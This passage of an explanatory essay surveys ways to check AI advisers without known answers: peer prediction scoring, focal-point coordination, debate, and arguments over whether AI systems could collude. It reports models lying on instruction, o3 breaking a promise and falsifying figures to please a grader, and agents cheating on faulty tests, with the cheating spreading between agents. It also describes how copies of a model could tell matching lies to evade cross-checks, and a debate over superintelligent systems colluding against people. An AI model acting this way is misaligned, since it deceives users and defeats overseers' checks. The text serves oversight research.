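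*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used Prelec's method. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) points out that the method's original version needs a very large number of respondents, and that other strategies may be rewarded as highly as honesty.

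### Scoring a model by its peers

Qiu and colleagues adapted a later design by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, which gives respondents three different roles. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question separately.
2. The program picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely it was that the target would give the answer it gave.
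4. The expert reads the source's answer and makes the estimate again.
5. The program scores the source by how much its answer improved the estimate.
6. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

The score for one pair is

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source earns a positive score if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The target earns nothing, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that it still has a reason to be honest because respondents don't know which role they have when they answer.

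Most of the answers were 300 to 1,000 words long. The expert gives a probability to each word of the target's actual answer, and the program combines these into a probability for the whole answer. Before each estimate, the expert sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so it can learn their habits.

In the paper's example, three participants answer a legal question about when the "best evidence rule" does not apply. One of them, Eve, gives a strange answer about an expert in mind-reading. A separate expert, which predicts participants' answers, gives another participant's answer a log probability of −309.0 before seeing Eve's answer and −325.4 after. Eve's answer made the prediction worse, so she scores the difference, −16.4, for that pair.

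Because a separate expert makes the prediction, a participant can improve it only through its own answer. If the participants predicted each other's answers themselves, as they do in Prelec's method, one could make honest predictions and still answer the question at random.

### A yes/no example

Suppose two models, a source and a target, answer yes-or-no questions. Yes and no are equally likely, and two honest answers match 80% of the time. Before the expert sees the source's answer, it gives the target's answer a 50% chance. If the two answers match, the source scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47. If they differ, it scores ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −0.92. An honest source averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, which is about 0.19. If the source reverses its answers while the target stays honest, their answers match only 20% of the time, and the source's average falls to −0.64.

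These scores assume that the expert expects honest answers. They change if it has learned what the models are doing:

| What the models do | Expert expects honesty | Expert has learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Only the source reverses its answers | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0.47 | 0 |

Always saying "yes" scores more than twice as high as honesty if the expert doesn't adapt, because the answers match every time and the expert treats each match as informative. Once the expert has noticed the pattern, it gives a probability of 1 that the target will say "yes" before it reads the source's answer. Reading that answer doesn't change the probability, so the score is ln(1 ÷ 1), or zero. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that in early versions of peer prediction, such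 uninformative answers could score higher than honest ones. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Schoenebeck and Yu's design was the first to reduce their score to zero without comparing answers across many similar questions.

But adapting also removes the penalty for lying alone. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes is as informative as an honest one to anyone who knows it does this. The expert can learn to reverse its answers, but the official who takes them at face value is still misled.

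### What the theorems promise

If the expert's estimates are accurate, a source's average score equals the mutual information between the two models' answers, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. Whatever rule a model uses to disguise its answers, the disguise can preserve this information or lose some of it, but can't add any. No disguise can therefore score higher than honesty on average, though consistently reversing the answers can score the same.

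The paper's first theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts give the same probability to every possible combination of answers. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The experts are part of the equilibrium too, because the algorithm also scores their predictions. Honesty here means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is right. Two models with the same misconception can both report it sincerely and score well, so the theorem does not protect against correlated errors.

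Real models don't all hold the same beliefs, so the second theorem replaces the shared prior with a large and varied pool. It assumes that participants and experts draw their beliefs independently from the same population, and that those beliefs can differ only so much. If the pool is large enough, it is very likely that no participant can gain more than a small amount by lying while the others are honest.

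"Large enough" can be very large. The condition includes the term

(16L ÷ ε²) × ln(L ÷ ε² + 1 ÷ δ)

where L measures how far beliefs differ, ε is the gain from lying that the theorem still allows, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose that two members' probabilities for the same answer never differ by more than a factor of about 2.7 (L = 1), and set ε to 0.1 and δ to 5%. The term comes to about 7,700. Worst-case bounds like this are often much stricter than necessary, but the main experiments used at most 16 participants, so their results can't be credited to the theorem.

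### When honesty scores badly

The assumption about beliefs matters most for an adviser that knows far more than the expert. Suppose a medical adviser knows that the recommended dose of a drug has changed and that the other models learned the old dose. The expert knows neither fact. It considers the two doses equally likely and expects honest answers to match 80% of the time, as in the yes/no example. If the adviser is 95% sure that the target will give the old dose, it expects to score −0.85 by giving the new one and 0.40 by giving the old one. The method therefore rewards the adviser for stating something it knows to be false. An expert that knew about the outdated training data would remove this reward, but people would use peer prediction mainly where they lack such knowledge.

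Qiu and colleagues raise a related problem in their slides. If only one participant knows a fact, mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict the others' answers, so the participant has no incentive to report it. An adviser that had discovered a new side effect, for example, would gain nothing by reporting it. They again suggest using a large and diverse group, in which no participant can be sure it is the only one that knows.

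### Retraining a deceptive model

For their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that answered 50.8% of them correctly and trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers until its accuracy fell. Then they tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. They ranked answers by peer prediction score, paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and trained the model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the trained model's size.

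| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the loss, though "a little over half" would be more accurate. That is still striking for such a weak expert. They repeated the retraining with rewards from an AI judge, a model that rates each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert did better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

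The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the model becoming more honest. Training on high-scoring answers could also improve a model that makes sincere mistakes, although Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction training had little effect on ordinary models.

### Weak experts and weak judges

A judge has to recognise a good answer, which gets harder as the model it is judging becomes more capable. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. In each test, all the participants were the same model, instructed to be either honest or deceptive. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than random guessing at identifying the deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally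 worked better as the size gap widened.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who listens to an informant. A juror who can't solve the problem alone has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and a lie does a lot of damage. The scores of honest and deceptive informants therefore differ more than they would with a juror who can work out the answer alone and learns little from the informant.

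The opposite also holds: a strong expert can make peer prediction worse. In another test, the participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
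| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers that scored higher were slightly more likely to be wrong. Someone who chose the expert carelessly could therefore reward mistakes. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some questions that people can check.

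All of these correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome, but that explains only part of it. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated the half of the answers that were right from the half that were wrong, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The score for a single answer is therefore a weak signal. It also varies a good deal with the choice of models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when the expert had 3 billion.

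Averages over many questions are more reliable. If an honest model has a 55% chance of outscoring a deceptive one on each question, it will almost certainly outscore it on most of a thousand independent questions. This makes the method better suited to ranking or training models than to deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

Comparing answers also works much better in some subjects than in others. Models' average scores correlated with their average accuracy at 0.80 across areas of mathematics and 0.82 across areas of biology. The correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Questions about whether a country is safe for returning dissidents are probably more like humanities and general knowledge questions than mathematics questions.

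### Lies told on instruction

Qiu and colleagues told most of the deceptive participants to lie. They asked for answers that were false but extremely convincing, and another step removed any hints that an answer was untrue. The researchers therefore knew which participants were lying, but these lies differ from the ones people have most reason to fear. These participants lied on every question, so an average over many questions could expose them. An adviser that lied once in a thousand answers would have almost the same average as an honest one.

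The participants also had no reason to care about their scores. A model that wanted to mislead people and knew about the scoring could look for false answers that its peers were likely to repeat, or mix one false claim into an otherwise accurate reply. Because the score covers the whole text, the accurate parts might outweigh the lie.

Qiu and colleagues ran one test that was more realistic, with a model called MisleadLM. Its developers had trained it on human approval, and it had learned to mislead people without being told to. Peer prediction again worked better with weaker experts. This is good evidence that the results don't depend entirely on the wording of the instructions. However, nobody had trained MisleadLM to fool peer prediction.

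### More than one deceiver

Both theorems cover only the case where one participant lies and its peers are honest. But if an AI adviser is deceptive, its copies may well be too. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in an appendix they tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver among the four participants scored worse than its honest peers, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. With this smaller expert, a deceiver would still usually have raised its own score by switching to an honest answer while the others kept lying.

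The smaller expert's results are encouraging, but all the participants were copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, and the deceivers shared only a general instruction to lie, not a specific story. Deceivers that all told the same lie would make one another's answers much easier to predict. In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families, or equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weaker experts still did better, so the method does not just reward similarity to an honest majority.

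A minority of respondents can gain by lying together. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which 100 respondents each receive a "high" or "low" signal and are scored by an older form of peer prediction. With the probabilities in that example, a respondent's score averages about 0.63 if everyone is honest. If a group of 40 always reports "high", its members average about 0.68, and by the same arithmetic a group of 28 would be enough to gain. The scoring is fixed in advance, so it resembles the expert that never learns the pattern. Members who received a "low" signal would score slightly worse than by being honest, so the group has to stick to the plan even when some members lose by it.

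### What happened when people played

People can find such strategies without talking to each other. Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people online for a Halloween game. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on how their claim compared with the other players' claims. Players couldn't send messages, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

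Under one of the payment rules, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, while players in a group that always named the same candy would each get $1.20 or $1.50. When uninformative claims paid better than honest ones, most players settled on them. Gao, Mao and colleagues then changed the rules so that giving the same answer every time was no longer profitable. Players largely stopped doing it but still didn't become honest. Most players were consistently truthful only when their pay did not depend on peer prediction.

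The instructions said these players could claim either candy, so they were given no moral reason to be honest, and their payment rules were older than the one Qiu and colleagues use. Still, the experiment shows that people may not choose an honest equilibrium even when one exists in theory. A developer who trains several models together on peer prediction scores would face the same uncertainty about which equilibrium they reach. Qiu and colleagues list training the source, target and expert together as future work.

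### Why reversed answers are so hard to rule out

The tie between honest and reversed answers in the yes/no example also arises in other peer prediction methods. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a large class of these methods can never guarantee honesty a strictly higher score than a scheme in which everyone swaps the answers according to the same rule. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score for language models, but it has the same limit. The score is the squared determinant of a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs together. In the yes/no example, the table of probabilities for honest answers has 0.4 in the two matching cells and 0.1 in the others, so the determinant is 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. If one model reverses its answers, the determinant becomes −0.15, and its square is the same. If both models always say "yes",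 the score is zero.

According to *Carrot and Stick* (2024), knowing how common each answer should be could break the tie. If an auditor knows that about 90% of the true answers are "no" and the models say "yes" 90% of the time, the reversal is obvious. When both answers are equally common, as in the example, this knowledge doesn't help, and the auditor needs a few questions with known answers.

Kong and Schoenebeck think people are unlikely to swap answers this way, because it takes extreme coordination and is risky for anyone who gets it wrong. They also designed a method that discourages other kinds of collusion by paying individuals for agreeing with others and the whole group for disagreement. Colluders who know each other's plans will agree more to raise their own pay, which lowers the group's. The argument about coordination is weaker for instances of one model than for strangers,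 because the instances' shared training might lead them to the same rule.

### Using some answers that people can check

Matching answers are easier to deal with when the auditor knows where they come from. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* looks at online workers who are supposed to label data themselves but copy the labels from a chatbot. Ordinary peer prediction would reward these workers because their answers match. The paper's method also collects labels from the chatbot, then rewards only the agreement that the chatbot's labels don't explain. An auditor could do the same for a known bias of a model family. A hidden lie is harder to correct for, because the auditor has no copy of it.

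Preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible, according to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people evaluate one another. The survey finds that groups can manipulate most of these systems. One example is an aid programme that pays anyone whose neighbour confirms that they are poor, which gives neighbours a reason to vouch for each other. Qiu and colleagues hope that a large and diverse group, possibly including humans as well as models, would make collusion harder, but they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

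If people can check even a small share of the answers, a simpler reward may work better. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared peer prediction with random spot checks. In their spot-check scheme, a trusted evaluator checks some reports and pays for agreement with the evaluator's own assessment. Unchecked reports earn a fixed payment. They proved that this gives stronger incentives to be honest than a large set of peer prediction methods, while needing fewer checks. Respondents gain nothing by coordinating on the same lie, because nobody's payment depends on what the others say.

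For a developer, this means having experts check a random sample of a model's answers and rewarding the model based on the results, much like the audits Armstrong proposed for oracles. This is feasible for questions about drug doses or asylum policy, where an expert can look up the answer. It is much harder for questions that no human expert can settle, because a capable model might recognise those questions and be honest only on the others.

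## Could separate instances tell the same lie without communicating?

When no expert can settle a question, an auditor can only compare the instances' answers, which won't expose a lie that every instance tells.

Two instances tell the same lie only if they both lie on the same question and choose the same false answer. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two lies match. Armstrong's idea of limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" leaves less room for manipulation, but it also gives lying instances fewer ways to contradict each other. Two lies are more likely to differ on a question with many false answers, such as which court is handling a bankruptcy.

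Separate instances could tell the same lie without communicating in three ways. Training may have given them all the same motive, one falsehood may be the obvious choice, or each instance may expect its copies to decide as it does. All three involve deception, unlike the honest mistakes that models share.

### The same training incentive

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking.

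As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model behaves like an honest one. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then received a programming task that they could finish only with an editing tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

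The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved partway through its training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. That version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. It became mostly honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but its behavior barely changed when it believed that OpenAI's leadership did. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

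Neither version had been through safety training, so these figures don't show how often a finished adviser would behave this way. The researchers also measured how far the model followed the grader's supposed coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, that tendency rose clearly on some tests, but the increase was small or uncertain on others.

Separate instances could tell the same lie without communicating if they all aim to please the same grader. Suppose the grader gave higher marks to firm answers than to doubtful ones. Asked separately whether a country is safe for returning dissidents, each instance might work out that a firm "yes" would score well and give that answer. The answer could be deceptive or a sincere mistake, and an auditor comparing the answers would see the same agreement either way.

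*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how an incentive can lead separate agents to the same misconduct. AI agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and could be passed only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. When agents working alone also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had neither this sentence nor any teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 did. Cheating on a programming test isn't the same as lying to a user, but the 30 agents cheated without seeing one another's work.

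Asking a model from another company may not remove the motive. Aiming for the grader's approval earns reward in almost any kind of reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues review signs of it in models from several developers. Asking another model might still help, because different graders can reward different answers, so two reward-seeking models might tell different lies.

If an auditor tells one instance that graders favour one answer and tells another that they favour a different one, the models may recognise the statements as a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of this. In one, GPT-5.5 noticed that the user and the grader wanted different things, and sided with the user because it thought it was being tested on whether it would. This is one reason the researchers instilled the beliefs through training, which someone using a commercial chatbot can't do.

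### An obvious common choice

When several lies are available, instances with the same motive still have to pick the same one for their answers to match. People solve similar problems with what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out to everyone involved. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they pick the same one. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do much better because they tend to pick numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. Nothing in the rules favours these numbers, but each player can guess that the other will notice them too.

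Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models do this. They gave 301 people and 16 models twelve open requests, such as to name a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some were asked only for a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers matched:

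| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model matched more often than people did, even without a reason to, and having a reason raised the rate further. Part of that increase came from switching to more obvious answers. Models said "1" about 6% of the time when they were only asked to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner.

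An auditor who asks copies for varied answers may not get them. When the task was to differ, copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time, as the last row shows. Making the models' choices more random reduced matching in all three tasks, but copies still matched more often than people did when the task was to differ.

In the earlier example, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and honest instances agree 81% of the time. If deceptive instances matched as often as people trying to coordinate (31%), agreement would lower the official's suspicion to about 9%. If they matched as often as copies trying to coordinate (72%), agreement would lower it only to about 18%, making the second opinion almost useless.

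However, naming a city is much easier than inventing a convincing lie, and nobody in these experiments was asked to deceive. Asking about several details still helps. Even if two copies matched on each invented detail 72% of the time, they would match on all five separate details only 19% of the time.

Models also have trouble with some focal points. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When trying to coordinate, the main group of models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Extra reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then picked whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. An auditor can exploit this by showing each instance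 the options in a different order, so that instances that pick the first option no longer give the same answer.

Using different models should also make a match less likely. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models gave the same answer 36% of the time when they had no reason to match, compared with 58% for copies. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) also found that copies of one model coordinate more readily than a mixture of models. But different models still matched much more often than people, who did so 14% of the time.

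### Expecting copies to decide alike

An instance that lies to serve some aim takes a risk, because another instance may tell the truth and expose it. Let q be the chance that the other instance gives the same false answer, G what the liar gains if the lie succeeds, and L what it loses if the answers differ and someone investigates. Lying pays, compared with honesty, when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as q > L ÷ (G + L). If being caught costs nine times as much as success is worth, lying pays only when the chance of a match is above 90%.

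An instance might conclude that q is close to 100% even if it knows only that the other instance is a copy. The copy has the same training and is considering the same question, so it will probably reason the same way and reach the same decision, whether that is to lie or to be honest. The instance can then treat its decision as a decision for both of them, which makes the threat of exposure much less of a deterrent to lying.

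This reasoning applies better to whether to lie than to which lie to tell. Copies word their answers with some randomness, so two that both decide to lie might still invent different details unless one falsehood stands out.

Current models show little sign of gaining much from such reasoning. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was an identical copy. The models discussed this in their written reasoning, but the information had little effect on how often their answers matched. This is weak reassurance, because the copies' answers already matched often without it. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier, and they had nothing at stake in choosing a colour.

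An auditor can make the reasoning less reliable by giving instances different background information and not revealing how many there are or which models they run on. An instance that doesn't know what the others have been told can't be sure they face the same decision. A capable model might still guess that they do, as the owner in the online puzzle realised.

### The case that collusion can be prevented

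Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people could get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust individually. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he suggests having some systems compete to propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and others monitor the results, while people make the choices. If a single critic pointed out a misleading proposal, the other systems' deception could fail.

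The argument, adapted from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists conditions that make collusion harder. They work better against some kinds of matching lie than others:

| Condition | Why it could prevent a matching lie | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems, all of which must take part | One honest answer raises an alarm | A lie told by many copies with the same motive |
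| Different histories, roles and goals | The systems share fewer motives and focal points | A motive that most developers' training produces |
| Little communication | The systems can't agree on a story or repair a mismatch | Any lie that needs no messages |
| Single decisions, with little view of what others do | The systems can't build trust or learn which lies match | A habit already learned in training |
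| Little shared knowledge of the situation | A system can't tell who else is answering | A lie that seems useful in any situation |

Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to meet these conditions. Using varied systems and critics improves answers, and running a fixed model afresh on each problem makes its results more stable.

Using more systems could make a shared lie easier to deter if they decide independently. Suppose a system thinks that each other system has a 95% chance of joining in a lie. By the formula for when lying is worthwhile, if there is one other system, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter the lie. With 19 others deciding independently, the chance that all of them join is only 38%, and a penalty of about 60% of the gain is enough. But if all 20 are copies that decide alike, the chance stays at 95%, and the penalty must still be more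 than 19 times the gain.

### The reply that smarter systems would cooperate

Yudkowsky, the early critic of oracles, rejected Drexler's argument in an online discussion. He asked readers to imagine 20 systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by exposing one another. He thought it arrogant for people to assume they could make such systems betray each other. The systems wouldn't have to exchange messages. Each could consider what the others were probably like and how they would reason, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

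On this view, the systems wouldn't need similar goals either. Two systems with entirely different goals might both prefer an even chance of control to being switched off by people. Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't join such a bargain because they couldn't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements would prevent collusion. One failed example doesn't refute this, and ruling out every arrangement would take something close to a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce such a proof, and that some possible group of 20 superintelligent systems would include one that betrayed the rest. But he doubted that developers could find such a group with current training methods.

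He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, and asked what people could do with them before someone built stronger ones. Drexler suggested using them for engineering, planning and testing, to build up defences before more dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky saw a further danger in having AI systems look for each other's lies, because they would have to become good at thinking about deception. He preferred a system that worked on one technical problem and never thought about minds.

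Each side relies on premises that the other disputes. Drexler's argument requires that developers can make highly capable systems different enough in the ways that matter, and that people can recognise a critic's honest objection. If nine systems defend a false answer and one disputes it, somebody has to investigate instead of going with the majority. His argument needs only that a safe arrangement exists, but a developer also has to know whether a particular arrangement is safe.

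Yudkowsky's argument requires the systems to have goals beyond the current answer, since a system that cares only about answering the present question gains nothing from conspiring. Each system must also work out that the others exist and predict them accurately, even when developers have withheld information about them. Finally, each must gain more by cooperating than by exposing the others. Drexler thought that even very capable systems would correctly infer that varied critics were checking them and see collusion as too risky.

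Another participant in the debate accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups but agreed with Yudkowsky about contests between two AI systems with few restrictions. The participant expected collusion in those contests to become almost certain as the systems grew more capable. This is plausible, since each system has to predict only one other and no third party can interfere.

The experiments with current models can't settle what superintelligent systems would do, but they suggest that variety among systems matters more than how many there are. Twenty copies with the same reward-seeking habit could give the same misleading answer without bargaining or predicting each other, so both sides' arguments about cooperation would be irrelevant. Variety is hard to get, because even models from rival companies make many of the same honest mistakes. A developer following Drexler's plan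 would probably gain more from training systems with different graders and data than from running more copies.

### Should instances confer before answering?

Letting instances discuss a question might help them correct honest mistakes. But it also lets lying instances make their answers consistent, and it can make agreement less informative even when none of them is lying.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compared two approaches on 1,189 questions about whether an event had happened, such as whether a certain actor had hosted a television show. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same search results. In one approach, they answered separately and voted. In the other, each answered, read the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could change its answer before the vote.

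The separate panel was right on 83.4% of questions when the votes were weighted by the models' confidence, slightly better than the best single model at 82.4%. The panel that conferred was right on only 76.1%. Kota blames persuasion, with confident but mistaken models talking others out of correct answers, but the models changed just 88 of 3,567 answers after conferring, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which is far too few to explain a gap of seven percentage points. The models in this panel must already have been less accurate in the first round, before they saw one another's answers, possibly because Kota used separate prompts for them.

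The results are more useful for showing how reliable agreement is. When the models answered separately, their unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and their split decisions 57.8%, so disagreement was a useful warning. But of the roughly 203 questions that a simple majority got wrong, 114 had unanimous answers, so disagreement gave no warning of more than half the errors.

Letting the models confer made disagreement even less useful as a warning. In that panel, the models initially disagreed on 187 questions and reached agreement on 58 of them after reading each other's reasoning. Those 58 answers were right only 56.9% of the time, barely better than the 52.7% on questions where they still disagreed. An official who saw only the final answers would have seen no sign of disagreement on about 25 wrong ones. The solution is to record every instance's answer before any discussion and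 treat an initial disagreement as a warning even if the instances later agree.

Contact between agents can also spread misconduct. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated on the programming tests. The rate was 94% when agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when they could see only honest work. An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to cheat and that the grader will reward it, so contact can strengthen a motive that training has already created.

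Catching a cheat didn't always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

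Honest messages spread too. In one set of trials, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to two after a second warning. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start among advisers answering questions.

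These results give another reason to put each question to a fresh instance. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record of teammates' work was now empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

Teams can also do worse because each member leaves the checking to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the models had to choose which one to sacrifice. Either one agent did the whole job, or a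 manager divided it among eight others.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview teams did only about three points worse than single agents, and the three behaviours explained the difference less well.

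Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably solved the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. For a panel of advisers, this suggests giving every instance the whole question and not telling it that others will check the answer. The experiments tested only Claude models working towards a shared goal, so the remedy addresses carelessness rather than deception. If the agent in charge were deceptive, its authority would make its lies harder to catch.

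## Does showing people rival answers help them judge?

When separate instances disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. If that person picks the more persuasive answer, the comparison has shown that there is a disagreement but hasn't protected anyone from a wrong answer. It could even do harm, because someone who would have accepted a right answer may switch after reading a clever argument for a wrong one.

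### Debate and consultancy

Much of the research on this problem concerns debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two instances of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater invents something, the other can challenge it, and the judge only has to follow the point in dispute. Suppose one instance tells an official that a country is safe for returning dissidents, and the other replies that police arrested three of them at the airport last month. The official may be unable to assess the country's politics but can look up the arrests.

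In a debate, each instance is assigned a side. Even if both would have given the same answer, one has to argue against it, so a debate can turn up an objection that comparing their own answers would miss.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one instance argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right on only 50% of questions, which is easy for debate to beat. Open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it considers correct, is closer to how people use chatbots. It is also much harder to beat, because a judge who always believes an adviser that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

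These instances argue for false answers because they are told to, as the bank's chatbot was in the Bayreuth experiment. The experiments therefore test how well people resist false arguments, not deception in the strict sense.

### Early results

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read and quote from the stories, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76% and 48%.

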